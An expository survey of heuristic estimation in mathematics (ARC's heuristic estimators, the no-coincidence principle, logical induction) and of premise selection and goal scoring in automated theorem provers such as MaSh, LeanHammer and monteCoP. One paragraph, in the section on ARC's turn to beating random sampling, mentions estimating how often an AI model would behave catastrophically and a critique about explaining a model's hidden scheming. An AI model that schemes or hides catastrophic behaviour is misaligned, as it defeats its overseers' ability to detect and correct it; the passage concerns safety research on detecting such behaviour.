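- Estimates are linear. Given the same arguments, the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Estimates respect proofs. For any proof that X is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments come with it.
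- An argument that has no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the two separate estimates. This is the presumption of independence.

The fourth and sixth conditions are informal, because nobody has an exact definition of "no bearing" or "no reason". In 2022 the three researchers knew of no estimator that met all six conditions.

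The conditions rule out some simple methods. Suppose the arguments are proofs of upper and lower bounds, and the estimator returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. The midpoint method gives each product an estimate of 1/2, for a total of 2, which breaks linearity. The presumption of independence gives each product an estimate of 1/4.

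### How a new argument revises an estimate

Much of this work uses Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and similar gates that turn a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The goal is to estimate the share of possible inputs for which the output is 1. Suppose one argument shows that the output is 1 only when ten intermediate values are all 1, and that each of them is 1 for half of the inputs. With no known connection between them, the estimate is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. If a second argument proves that two of the ten values are almost always equal, those two in effect count as one condition, and the estimate doubles to about 1/512.

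Revisions can raise or lower an estimate. Christiano and colleagues work through a series of them for the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, as if nobody had proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

| Consideration | Estimated chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Default, treating everything as independent | 2.8% |
| There is no solution in which the larger of a and b is 6 | 2.3% |
| A solution with a common factor would come from a smaller solution | 1.4% |
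| Sums a⁴ + b⁴ and fourth powers are both denser at the low end of each range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 on division by 5 | 2.2% |

Checking more small cases then brings the estimate close to zero.

Combining two arguments can be harder than assessing either one. Another of their examples is a network of weighted one-way roads between towns. The task is to estimate the total weight of all round trips that visit every town once, where a trip's weight is the product of its roads' weights. One argument corrects the simplest estimate for towns whose outgoing roads have low weights, and another does the same for incoming roads. Applying both corrections as if they were independent often works better than applying either alone, but when a few roads have most of the weight, the result can be worse than the simplest estimate. The method is based on hypothetically drawing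 roads at random in proportion to their weights. If the same road is drawn twice, some town has no outgoing road and some town has no incoming road, so these two failures tend to occur together. A further correction for this link improves the estimate again.

### The difference from random sampling

A simpler way to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 is to run it on a thousand random inputs and count. This works badly for rare events. Telling a share of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples, but an argument that the circuit outputs 1 only when 256 unrelated values are all 1 gives the first figure immediately. Sampling also doesn't explain the share, since it works equally well on a circuit scrambled to hide how it operates.

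Christiano and colleagues call sampling inductive, because it infers a circuit's behaviour on untested inputs from its behaviour on tested ones. They are looking for deductive estimators, which work from the circuit's definition. For example, suppose a sum has 2²⁵⁶ unknown terms, each with a default estimate of 0. If someone calculates 1,000 terms chosen at random and every one is 7, a deductive estimator raises its estimate of the sum by 7,000, because it changes its estimates only for the calculated terms. Sampling gives an estimate of about 7 × 2²⁵⁶, which is very probably much closer to the true sum.

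They accept that strong inductive evidence should outweigh a deductive estimate in practice. They study the deductive part separately because it might explain a result, as a proof often does. But they have no exact definition of the difference between deductive and inductive evidence. Their definition of a heuristic estimator allows sampling, and banning randomness would not exclude it, because a program could test a fixed list of inputs that looks random.

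### Why the simple version fails

The most developed estimator in the 2022 paper is *cumulant propagation*. It applies to circuits that add and multiply real numbers, with independent inputs drawn from the standard bell curve. The estimator goes through the circuit one step at a time, estimating the mean of each value and some of the *cumulants*, which measure how values vary together. For two values the cumulant is their covariance, and for a larger group it is the part of the joint variation that smaller groups don't account for. An argument is a list of cumulants to track, and the estimator treats all others as zero. For example, if it tracks only means, it estimates the mean of z² for an input z as 0 × 0 = 0, but if it also tracks the variance of z, it gets the correct answer, 1.

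Cumulant propagation satisfies every condition except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z, but the program has not tracked the covariance of X and Z and treats it as zero. Its estimate of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

A very short proof shows that a square can't be negative. Since X and Z both move closely with Y, a better default for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the estimate 0.42. This kind of repair takes only moderately more computing for covariances, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair for higher cumulants that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would be consistent with the proof, but it would discard the information behind the estimate, and a simple version would break linearity.

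### Spurious and selected arguments

An estimator that accepts arguments too freely can be misled. Suppose it treated the primes as a random set and let an argument add any proved property of the primes as a constraint on that set. Someone could then make almost any conclusion look probable by choosing a contrived property. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a test based on estimates that experts would be astonished to see revised, such as the one for twin primes. Once an estimator has a formal version of the standard argument for such an estimate, no set of further arguments should change its estimate much.

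Valid heuristic arguments can also mislead if someone chooses which ones to present. Suppose 100 unknown values are each +1 or −1, and 50 happen to be positive. The default estimate of their sum is 0, which is correct. Someone who calculates and presents only the 50 positive values raises the estimate to 50, although every calculation is right. This cannot happen with proofs, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion regardless of who chose it.

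Letting two sides take turns doesn't solve the problem. Suppose instead that a third of the values are +2 and the rest are −1, so they average zero. If each side reveals ten values, the side that wants a high estimate adds 20 and the other subtracts 10. Christiano and colleagues construct an infinite sum with a finite true value for which this kind of debate drives the estimate to infinity.

They reply that anyone using an estimator should also consider how the arguments were found. If an opponent searched for the strongest argument and produced a weak one, its weakness is evidence, but an estimator that receives only the arguments can't use that evidence. They also think the worst failures affect only badly behaved quantities. They say that if selection could also prevent convergence for ordinary quantities, it would call the whole project into question.

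### The no-coincidence principle

The three researchers did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. In a chapter on Boolean circuits in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) concentrated on two conditions, linearity and respect for proofs, then looked for others. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If an estimator returns 10 for some quantity, and estimates from the same arguments that this answer is 2 too low, it should have returned 12.

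The programme also depends on whether good arguments exist. In 1853 the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians took many decades to find a convincing explanation. It rests on the heuristic that the two remainders should balance among the primes and their powers taken together. The square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so the primes themselves must leave 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues predict that nearly every such regularity has an explanation of this kind, even when a proof is out of reach.

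Gowers states the general idea as the *no-coincidence principle*: if an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, posted in February 2025, turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which permute the strings of a given length, so no two inputs have the same output.

A reversible circuit on strings of 3n bits may have inputs that end in n zeros and whose outputs also end in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, about 1,024 of them should have outputs that do too. The chance that none do is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with no such inputs counts as an outrageous coincidence.

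The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a reasonably short string of advice. For every circuit with the coincidence, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The advice serves as the explanation. It can be less than a proof because the program may accept some circuits without the coincidence, as long as they are rare. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

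One objection is that mathematics contains many meaningless coincidences. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, answers by counting the possible coincidences. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten should occur for no particular reason. The principle applies only when coincidences occur much more often than expected from this count. In experiments with small reversible circuits, Neyman found that the structure responsible for the coincidence was obvious, though small circuits are the easiest case.

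### ARC's turn to beating random sampling

The conjecture dates from 2023. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its belief in its research agenda partly on it, but by the time of *A computational no-coincidence principle* the group had not worked on it directly for a while. During 2025 ARC took up a goal that is easier to measure. *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks. The accompanying conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. Hilton said in an October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, that any quantity random sampling can estimate should have a "mechanistic" algorithm, one that exploits the underlying structure, that estimates it at least as well. For example, ten thousand samples typically estimate a share near one half to within 0.005, so a mechanistic algorithm should be at least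 that accurate.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have since developed fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems that reduce to averages of random products. They eventually want to estimate how often an AI model would behave catastrophically, since such behaviour may be too rare for tests to reveal. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that an explanation of limited size would have to include a model's hidden scheming but omit other behaviour that matters just as little to the model's performance. A researcher who had rejoined ARC commented there that most of the critic's questions had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

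### Logical induction

The logical induction theory of Garrabrant's group doesn't require anyone to supply arguments. It produces a probability for every statement on every day of an endless series of days, in a market that works as follows:

1. A theorem-proving program works through the consequences of some axioms and publishes more theorems each day. It eventually publishes everything that the axioms imply.
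2. Each statement has a ticket that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The ticket's price is the market's probability for the statement.
3. The traders are programs that buy and sell tickets. They include every possible efficient strategy, where "efficient" means that the running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
4. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, such as $100, while its possible gains have no limit. Tickets on unsettled statements count at every combination of values that the published theorems still allow.

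The market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. This is weaker than the condition in the Dutch book argument, where no bookmaker may have a sure win of any size. A trader who knows a theorem early can make some money, but no efficient trader can keep making money forever at limited risk.

Several theorems follow from this condition. The price of each statement must converge. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high without end, gaining at least 20 cents each time. In the limit, the prices obey the ordinary axioms of probability, with provable statements going to 1 and refutable ones to 0. Statements that can be neither proved nor refuted converge to prices strictly between 0 and 1.

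The market can also price theorems accurately before they are proved. If an efficient program can list theorems one by one, the market eventually prices each new entry close to $1 on the day it appears, even if its proof will take far longer. Prices are also calibrated in the long run, because if only 20% of the statements priced at about 30 cents turned out true, a trader could profit by selling those tickets. The guarantee is weaker when answers arrive slowly. The average error must keep returning close to zero, but it may drift away in between.

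Such a market provably exists, and an explicit algorithm constructs it. Oscar Cunningham outlines the algorithm in the comments on *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016). It combines all the efficient traders into one "trading firm", which would exploit the market if any of them could. Each trader has to change its orders gradually as prices change, so it can't, for example, switch suddenly from buying to selling at 60 cents. Under that restriction, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices at which the firm would make no trades. The algorithm finds those prices every day, so neither the firm nor any trader in it can exploit the market.

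### A far digit of π

Yuan introduces the theory with the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, which is far beyond what any computer can calculate. Suppose that on day n the market opens a ticket on the claim that the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7, so the ticket for Yuan's digit appears on day 100. An efficient trader has no known way to calculate such digits in time, but it can still detect a mispriced ticket.

If new tickets kept selling for 13 cents and a tenth of the digits were 7s, a trader who sold them would gain an average of 3 cents per ticket. It could keep its stakes small and wait for old tickets to settle before selling more, which would limit its risk while its gains grew without bound. If the price stayed at 7 cents, it could buy instead. The price of new tickets therefore has to approach 10 cents. When the theorem-proving program works out a particular digit, the price of the ticket for that digit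 goes to $0 or $1.

The theorem assumes that the chosen digits show no pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. This assumption is stronger than the claim that all ten digits occur equally often in π, which Yuan described in 2016 as a wide open problem. If traders found a pattern in the digits, the market price would correctly move away from 10 cents.

### Limits and objections

All of these guarantees are about what happens eventually. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, because a trader can gain only a limited amount over those days. A market that priced every ticket at 99 cents for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days could still meet the condition. The theory therefore gives no guarantee about the price of Yuan's ticket on day 100.

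The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it must simulate a growing list of traders, check their finances against every combination of truth values still possible, and search for suitable prices. With 300 unsettled statements there can be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

In the discussion of Yuan's post, Corfield raised a different objection, that nobody can direct a logical inductor to look for evidence about a particular conjecture. Mathematicians, by contrast, form many of their beliefs through analogy. Leonhard Euler found the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … by treating (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial, long before a theorem justified doing so. Corfield thought that an account of mathematical belief should explain hunches like that.

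Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theory's authors, replied that a logical inductor does learn from some analogies. If an efficient program can list two sequences of hard statements, and matching entries are usually both true or both false, the prices of matching entries will converge, except where the market can do better by distinguishing them. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies fit this form. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but added that if mathematicians have a repeatable procedure for making good guesses, then presumably an efficient trader could use it, and the market would have to do at least as well. This is a strong long-run result, but it doesn't help anyone find the procedure.

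### Huang's prover

Both theories assign probabilities without trying to prove anything, but Huang (2019), in *On Learning to Prove*, designed a prover that would work directly from the probabilities it assigns to statements. It uses the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's method for listing every kind of world that a logical language can describe, up to a chosen level of detail. The prover gives each kind of world a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the kinds of world in which it holds.

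An invented language whose only property is "red" allows four possibilities at the first level of detail: only red things exist, only non-red things exist, both exist, or nothing exists. If each has weight 1/4, "everything is red" has probability 1/2, because it is true in the first case and trivially true in the last. If the prover refutes the last possibility, its weight is divided among the other three in proportion to their existing weights, so each now has 1/3, and the probability of "everything is red" falls to 1/3. If the prover then refutes the second and third possibilities, the probability rises to 1, and the refutations together prove that everything is red.

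More detailed possibilities split the weight of the ones above them. A contradiction may appear only at a deep level, so the prover can give weight to a possibility it later finds to be impossible. The design therefore avoids logical omniscience, and even two logically equivalent statements can have different probabilities. The prover never proves anything false as long as it gives zero weight only to possibilities it has already refuted. It could prove every theorem only if it gave zero weight to every contradictory possibility, which no program can do in general.

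The prover would learn good weights by playing a game called Pathfinder against itself, as programs have learned chess and Go. On each turn, a player is given a possibility and either passes a more detailed version of it to the opponent or challenges it as contradictory. The challenger wins if the possibility is contradictory and loses otherwise. Perfect players would never finish, because every consistent possibility has a more detailed version that is also consistent.

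Huang did not build the prover and describes the work as a thought experiment. Even with a single relation, "less than", and statements about only two objects at a time, there are 2⁵¹² possibilities, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Huang suggests grouping similar possibilities together, which would save space, but the prover would then be unable to prove some true statements.

### What a working prover could use

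To decide what to attempt, a prover needs to estimate how likely a statement is to be provable, but a heuristic estimator would give it something closer to the probability that the statement is true. That would still help it discard intermediate statements that are probably false, but it could also lead it to attempt statements it has no hope of proving. Christiano and colleagues describe a function f that gives 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no apparent pattern, and the claim that for every N above 100, more than 1% of its first N values are 1s. If the values behaved like coin tosses, the chance of an exception would be below 10⁻²⁸, so a good estimator would return a probability very close to 1. But a proof would have to use some structure in f, and there may be none. Christiano and colleagues suspect that most true statements of this sort are unprovable, and that mathematicians succeed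 because they choose subjects with more structure.

A logical inductor could estimate provability. "This prover will find a proof of this goal within an hour" is a statement about a computation, so it has a ticket, and the ticket's price is a provability estimate with a long-run guarantee of calibration. But running the prover for an hour would give the answer long before the market had calculated a price.

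A logical inductor would also respond slowly to a new heuristic argument. Christiano and colleagues point out that the standard argument for the twin prime conjecture would not raise the inductor's probability for it until arguments of that type had correctly predicted many other results. They think mathematicians are in the same position, relying on a form of reasoning that has worked well without knowing its rules. They suggest that a neural network trained to predict which statements are true might likewise learn to be a good heuristic estimator. That would give a prover usable numbers, but it would leave open their original question of which rules the network had learned.

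## Premise selection: predicting which known theorems a proof will need

Existing provers already score how likely a known theorem is to help in a new proof, which is a less ambitious task than estimating the probability that a conjecture is true. They use these scores for *premise selection*, which means choosing useful theorems from a library of proved ones. Mathlib has more than 285,000 theorems, and a program that may cite any of them at every step runs out of time because there are too many combinations to try. A selector scores each theorem for the current goal and passes only the best few dozen or few hundred to the prover.

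A premise-selection score estimates how likely a known theorem is to be useful for proving a given goal, which also depends on the prover. The theorem's probability of being true is already 1, because every theorem in the library has a proof. *DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet and colleagues, 2016) defines the task as predicting which premises will most likely lead a particular automatic prover, with limited resources, to a proof. At the time, such provers could prove 40% of the theorems in two large libraries, and could have proved at least 56% with a perfect choice of premises.

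### A naive Bayes ranker

A *hammer* is a tool that selects premises and sends them with the goal to external automatic provers. If they find a proof, the hammer rebuilds it inside the proof assistant. The best known is Sledgehammer, for the proof assistant Isabelle. In 2013 it gained a selector called MaSh, which learns from past proofs. *A Learning-Based Fact Selector for Isabelle/HOL* (Blanchette, Greenaway and colleagues) defines MaSh's score for a theorem as the probability that the goal's proof uses it.

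MaSh describes each statement by its *features*, such as the symbols it contains. Suppose the goal is to prove that applying a function to every item of a list and then reversing the list leaves its length unchanged. The goal's features are "length", "reverse" and "map", the usual name for applying a function to every item. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 past proofs.

| Theorem | Proofs that used it | Of these, goal has "length" | "reverse" | "map" | Score |
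|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping preserves length | 20 | 18 | 4 | 16 | 0.00288 |
| Reversing preserves length | 10 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0.00144 |
| Joining lists is associative | 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.00020 |
| Addition is commutative | 200 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.0000001 |

The ranker starts with the share of past proofs that used the theorem. For each feature, it then multiplies by the share of those proofs whose goals had that feature. For the first theorem, the score is 20/1,000 × 18/20 × 4/20 × 16/20 = 0.00288. A count of zero would make the product zero, so the ranker replaces that factor with a small fixed number, here 0.001. The multiplication relies on the presumption of independence, although "reverse" and "map" probably occur together more often than by chance.

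By Bayes's theorem, dividing each score by the share of all goals that have the three features gives a probability. If that share is 4 in 1,000, the first two theorems have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.36. These add up to more than 1 because one proof can use several theorems, and this one needs both.

The division doesn't affect the order, so MaSh skips it. MaSh also gives rare features more weight, penalises a theorem if the goal lacks features common in the theorem's past uses, and multiplies the terms by constants its developers found by experiment. The resulting score is good for ranking but is no longer a probability. To combine MaSh with other selectors, the developers used statistics from earlier proofs to convert ranks back into rough probabilities. They treat MaSh's first suggestion as about 15 times more likely than its fiftieth to appear in a successful proof.

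Sledgehammer's older selector, MePo, selects theorems that share symbols with the goal, then theorems that share symbols with those. *MaSh* (Kühlwein, Blanchette and colleagues) describes a goal about cryptographic protocols that has a simple proof from four lemmas. MePo ranked two of them 6,807th and 6,808th because they contain many symbols that the goal lacks, while the MaSh selector, which learns from earlier proofs, ranked all four in its top 45. On 2,787 lemmas from three projects, the provers' best success rate was 44.8% with MaSh, at 128 theorems per goal, and 38.2% with MePo, at 256. Supplying more theorems lowered the rate because the provers had more to search through. MaSh did slightly worse than MePo on a second benchmark, where it had less to learn from, but a combination of the two beat both.

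### Learned vectors

MaSh has little data on a new lemma, because few or no past proofs have used it. Later selectors avoid this problem with an *encoder*, a neural network that turns the text of a statement into a list of several hundred numbers, called a vector. A theorem's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the goal's vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The selector can compute and store the library's vectors in advance, so it only has to encode the goal and any new lemmas.

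The encoder trains on goals, each paired with a premise that its proof used and others that it did not. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) divides each premise's cosine with the goal by 0.05 and raises e to the result. Training tries to increase the used premise's share of the sum of these values. If the used premise has a cosine of 0.8 and two unused ones have 0.7 and 0.6, its share is e¹⁶/(e¹⁶ + e¹⁴ + e¹²), or about 0.87. Lowering the other two cosines to 0.5 and 0.4 raises the share to 0.997. This share is the probability of picking the used premise from these three, so it can't serve as the probability that the theorem is useful among all those in the library.

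Unused premises chosen at random are often easy to reject, so Alemi and colleagues ran a side process to find unused premises that their network had wrongly ranked high, and trained on those too. This doubled the number of theorems proved at a limit of 16 premises per goal. A premise unused in one proof may also be useful in another that nobody has seen. *Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by using Sledgehammer to find alternative proofs, which supplied 3.3 million of its 4.4 million training pairs.

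### Recall at k

The usual measure of a selector is *recall at k* (recall@k), the share of the premises in a known proof that appear among the selector's top k suggestions, averaged over many goals. In the list example, the known proof uses two theorems and the ranker puts them first and second, so recall@1 is 50% and recall@2 is 100%. The measure ignores how many irrelevant theorems are in the top k, which suits a hammer because a missing premise usually does more harm than a few irrelevant ones.

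High recall doesn't guarantee more proofs. Kaliszyk and Urban (2012), in *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck*, point out that theorems in large libraries often have alternative proofs, so a selector can miss the known premises and still supply enough for a different proof. The choice of known proofs can also bias a comparison between selectors. MaSh easily beat MePo at recovering the premises of human proofs, but it did slightly worse than MePo on machine-made proofs in two of three projects, and the provers had found those proofs using MePo. Developers therefore also run a prover on the selected premises and count the theorems it proves.

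### Results from DeepMath to LeanHammer

DeepMath was the first large-scale use of deep learning in theorem proving. Its network took a conjecture and a candidate premise and estimated the probability that the premise was useful. Alemi and colleagues tested it on about 2,700 theorems from the Mizar library that automatic provers could prove when given the right premises. With 16 premises per theorem, the prover succeeded on 30.5%, compared with 24.6% for an older method that used hand-designed features. With up to 1,024 premises, the rates were 67.9% and 65.1%, so the network's better ranking helped most when the prover was given few premises.

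Magnushammer selects premises in two stages. It first picks the 1,024 premises with the highest cosine similarity to the goal. A slower network then takes the goal and each premise together as input and estimates the probability that the premise is relevant. On 1,000 problems from Isabelle's archive of proofs, Magnushammer proved 59.5% in a single step, while Sledgehammer proved 38.3%.

Zhu and colleagues brought the approach to Lean with a selector, LeanPremise, and a hammer built around it, LeanHammer. They trained the selector on 5.8 million pairs from Mathlib and tested it on 500 held-out theorems. The table gives the share of these theorems that LeanHammer proved in at least one of four configurations.

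| Source of premises | Recall@32 | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% |
| ReProver, an earlier neural selector | 38.7% | 22.3% |
| MePo, adapted to Lean | 42.1% | 27.5% |
| LeanPremise | 72.7% | 33.3% |
| The human proof | 100% | 43.0% |

LeanPremise's recall is 73% higher than MePo's, but it led to only 21% more proofs. ReProver is at some disadvantage here because it was trained to find premises for the next tactic, not for the whole proof. In the last row, LeanHammer failed on 57% of the theorems even with the right premises, so selection is only part of the difficulty. Some goals did not translate into the external prover's language, and others needed induction or arithmetic that the prover couldn't do. Almost all the theorems LeanHammer proved have human proofs of one or two lines.

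More recent selectors combine text similarity with other information. *DAPS* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also encodes a theorem's position in the network of dependencies between results. On theorems from Mathlib files left out of training, it reached a recall@16 of 78.7%, compared with 67.3% for LeanHammer's selector.

Selecting lemmas by their similarity to the problem can fail completely when the proof uses a distant subject. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) has no factorisation over the whole numbers when p is prime. Mathlib has a short proof that uses three lemmas from separate files, two of them about *cyclotomic polynomials*, which the problem doesn't mention. In LeanSearch v2, a language model first sketches a proof, then searches for a lemma to support each step and revises the sketch if the library has nothing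 suitable. On 69 research-level theorems, the system found 46.1% of the necessary groups of lemmas within ten suggestions, compared with 9.3% for the best conventional premise selector.

### Whether large models still need retrieval

Large language models have seen much of Mathlib during training, so they might remember its theorems well enough to make selection unnecessary. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (Nabi, Vogl and Nabi, 2026) tested five models on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, with up to 32 attempts per problem. The models worked without help, with a graph linking 364 basic theorems and definitions, with a search of Mathlib, or with both the graph and the search. The five include two Goedel models, which are versions of the Qwen models with extra training on Lean proofs.

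| Model | No help | Graph | Mathlib search | Both | Solved in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 35 | 31 | 36 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 | 48 | 62 | 46 | 80 |
| Goedel-8B | 205 | 219 | 204 | 205 | 241 |
| Goedel-32B | 237 | 234 | 235 | 208 | 266 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 365 | 358 | 359 | 366 | 388 |

Training on Lean proofs gave the smaller model 172 more solutions, while the best form of help added 14. Searching Mathlib didn't raise any model's total. This supports the view that knowledge stored in the model matters more than such help, at least on competition problems. But as Nabi and colleagues say, the result doesn't apply to learned premise selection, because the search only matched the beginnings of theorem names.

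The last column suggests that help is useful on some problems and harmful on others. Part of the combined count's gain comes from having four times as many attempts. When each of the four conditions got eight attempts, matching the unaided model's total of 32, the combined count was still 27 above the unaided score for Goedel-8B and 5 above it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the combined runs get four fresh starts, while the unaided model spends all its attempts repairing a single proof.

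Learned selectors have done better. Chen and colleagues gave Goedel-8B the premises their selector chose and allowed it four attempts per problem. Its success rate on the 244 test problems of miniF2F rose from 49.9% to 54.0%, a gain of about ten problems. *Lean Finder* (2025) also reports small but consistent gains for two models that write a whole proof at once.

Retrieval matters more in harder mathematics. Gao and colleagues tested one proving procedure with different retrievers on problems at graduate level or above. It proved 20% of them with their retriever, 16% with the next best and 4% with none. They concede that a strong agent can make up for a weak retriever by rewording its searches, or do without one by proving the lemmas it needs. Retrieving more text does not always help either, since access to arXiv papers did not raise language models' scores on open conjectures.

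Large models therefore mostly don't need retrieval for competition problems, but they still do for research mathematics. A model can't remember a lemma added to the library after its training, and Chen and colleagues argue that provers tend to reuse popular lemmas and miss rare ones. Giving a model candidate premises doesn't fully solve this. *FormalML* (2025) found that, in complex proofs, provers often struggled to pick out the right premises from lists that also included irrelevant ones.

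### What a reader of the proof sees

A finished proof lists the premises it uses, though some may appear only in the compiled version, because Lean's simplification tactic can apply theorems that the author never typed. It doesn't list the premises that the selector ranked highly but the prover didn't use. Zhu and colleagues give a full example, a theorem that y divides x exactly when y is the greatest common divisor of x and y, up to factors such as −1. Their selector returned 32 premises, and LeanHammer's proof uses seven of them, ranked 1, 3, 4, 6, 10, 14 and 18. Mathlib's human proof is slightly different and doesn't use the premise ranked sixth. A reader of the machine's proof can check that this premise works but can't tell why the prover chose it or what the alternatives were.

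The omission doesn't affect correctness, but it makes the proof less useful to someone who wants to learn how to find a similar one. That person could at least trace a naive Bayes ranker's score to the past proofs behind it, but couldn't do the same for a cosine between two vectors of several hundred numbers.

Selection also affects the proof's length and what a reader needs to know. An agent that misses an existing lemma may prove its own version, so the reader has to follow an argument that a citation could have replaced. A good selector can shorten the proof about (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) to a few citations, but a reader who doesn't know cyclotomic polynomials may find the longer textbook proof easier to follow.

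## TacticToe and AlphaProof: predicting whether a goal can be proved

A prover with good premises still has to choose which unfinished goal to work on next. Each tactic can leave several new goals, and each goal allows dozens of further tactics, so the search soon has far more branches than it can follow. Many provers therefore score the goals they reach and spend most of their time on the promising ones. The earliest scores came from counting past successes. Later provers used neural networks, and some systems from 2026 ask a language model for a probability.

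### Counting past successes

Färber, Kaliszyk and Urban (2016), in *Monte Carlo Connection Prover*, described monteCoP, to their knowledge the first theorem prover to use *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that had recently transformed computer Go. The program keeps a tree of the positions it has reached. In each round it walks down from the top, and at every fork it takes the branch with the highest value of

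average reward + K × √(2 ln n / m),

where n counts visits to the fork, m counts visits to the branch, and K is a constant. The second term favours neglected branches. Suppose one branch has an average reward of 0.6 and has had 90 of the 100 visits, while another has an average of 0.4 and has had 10. With K = 1 they score 0.92 and 1.36, so the program tries the neglected one. At the bottom it adds a new position, gives it a reward between 0 and 1, and updates the averages on the way back up.

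A Go program can find a reward by playing random moves until the game ends. Random proof steps almost never end in a proof, so monteCoP needed an estimate of the chance that an unfinished position would lead to one. It works with *literals*, which are basic statements or their negations, such as "7 is prime" or "x is not even", and with *clauses*, which here are groups of literals that it has to prove together. A conventional version of the prover first attempted 1,000 training problems and solved 314 of them, recording how often it had proved each literal and how often it had failed. If it proved a literal p times and failed n times, the success rate is p/(p + n). One or two attempts are weak evidence, so monteCoP adjusts the rate:

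provability = 1 + c × (p/(p + n) − 1), where c = 1 − a/((p + n)ᵇ + 1).

The certainty c approaches 1 as attempts accumulate, and a and b are constants. A literal new to the prover gets a provability of 1. The provability of a clause is the product of the provabilities of its literals, which relies on the same presumption of independence that number theorists use for primes. The table shows the calculation for an invented clause with a = b = 1.

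| Literal | Proved | Failed | Certainty | Provability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | – | 1.00 |
| **Whole clause** | | | | **0.41** |

Independence is doubtful when literals share a variable. For example, "x is an even prime" and "x is greater than 10" are each easy to prove for some x, but no x satisfies both.

Färber and colleagues also tried scoring a whole position by multiplying the scores of its clauses. Ten clauses like the one above would give about 0.0001, and in their experiments the product was very often 0, because one literal with a bad record was enough to reduce it to 0. They turned to the minimum and several kinds of average instead.

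On test problems from the Mizar library, monteCoP solved 49 with a constant reward and 64 with the learned reward plus a preference for small clauses. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of those two changes, so the learned reward may account for only part of the improvement. The conventional prover solved 84 problems, but it didn't solve 15 of the 64 that monteCoP did.

### Updating on an unfinished search

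The progress of a search is also evidence of whether a goal can be proved, and unlike a success count, it changes as the prover works on a new problem. Horvitz and Klein (2013) showed how to use this evidence in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, a 1995 conference paper that went online in 2013. Their prover tests whether a conclusion follows from premises in propositional logic, where statements are combined with "and", "or" and "not". It looks for a counterexample, a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false. If it searches every possibility and finds none, the conclusion follows.

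An unsuccessful search therefore raises belief in the claim. A true claim is certain to survive the search, so the formula behind Pólya's patterns applies again. Its only inputs are the claim's prior probability and the chance that a false claim would have survived this much searching.

Horvitz and Klein ran the prover on 750 random problems, and the claim was true in 30% of them. After covering 40% of the search space, the prover had still not found a counterexample for 20% of the false claims. A claim with no counterexample by that point therefore has a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.68, of being true. Sorting the literals beforehand helped the prover find counterexamples sooner, so only 8% of false claims remained unrefuted at the same point, and the probability rose to 0.84.

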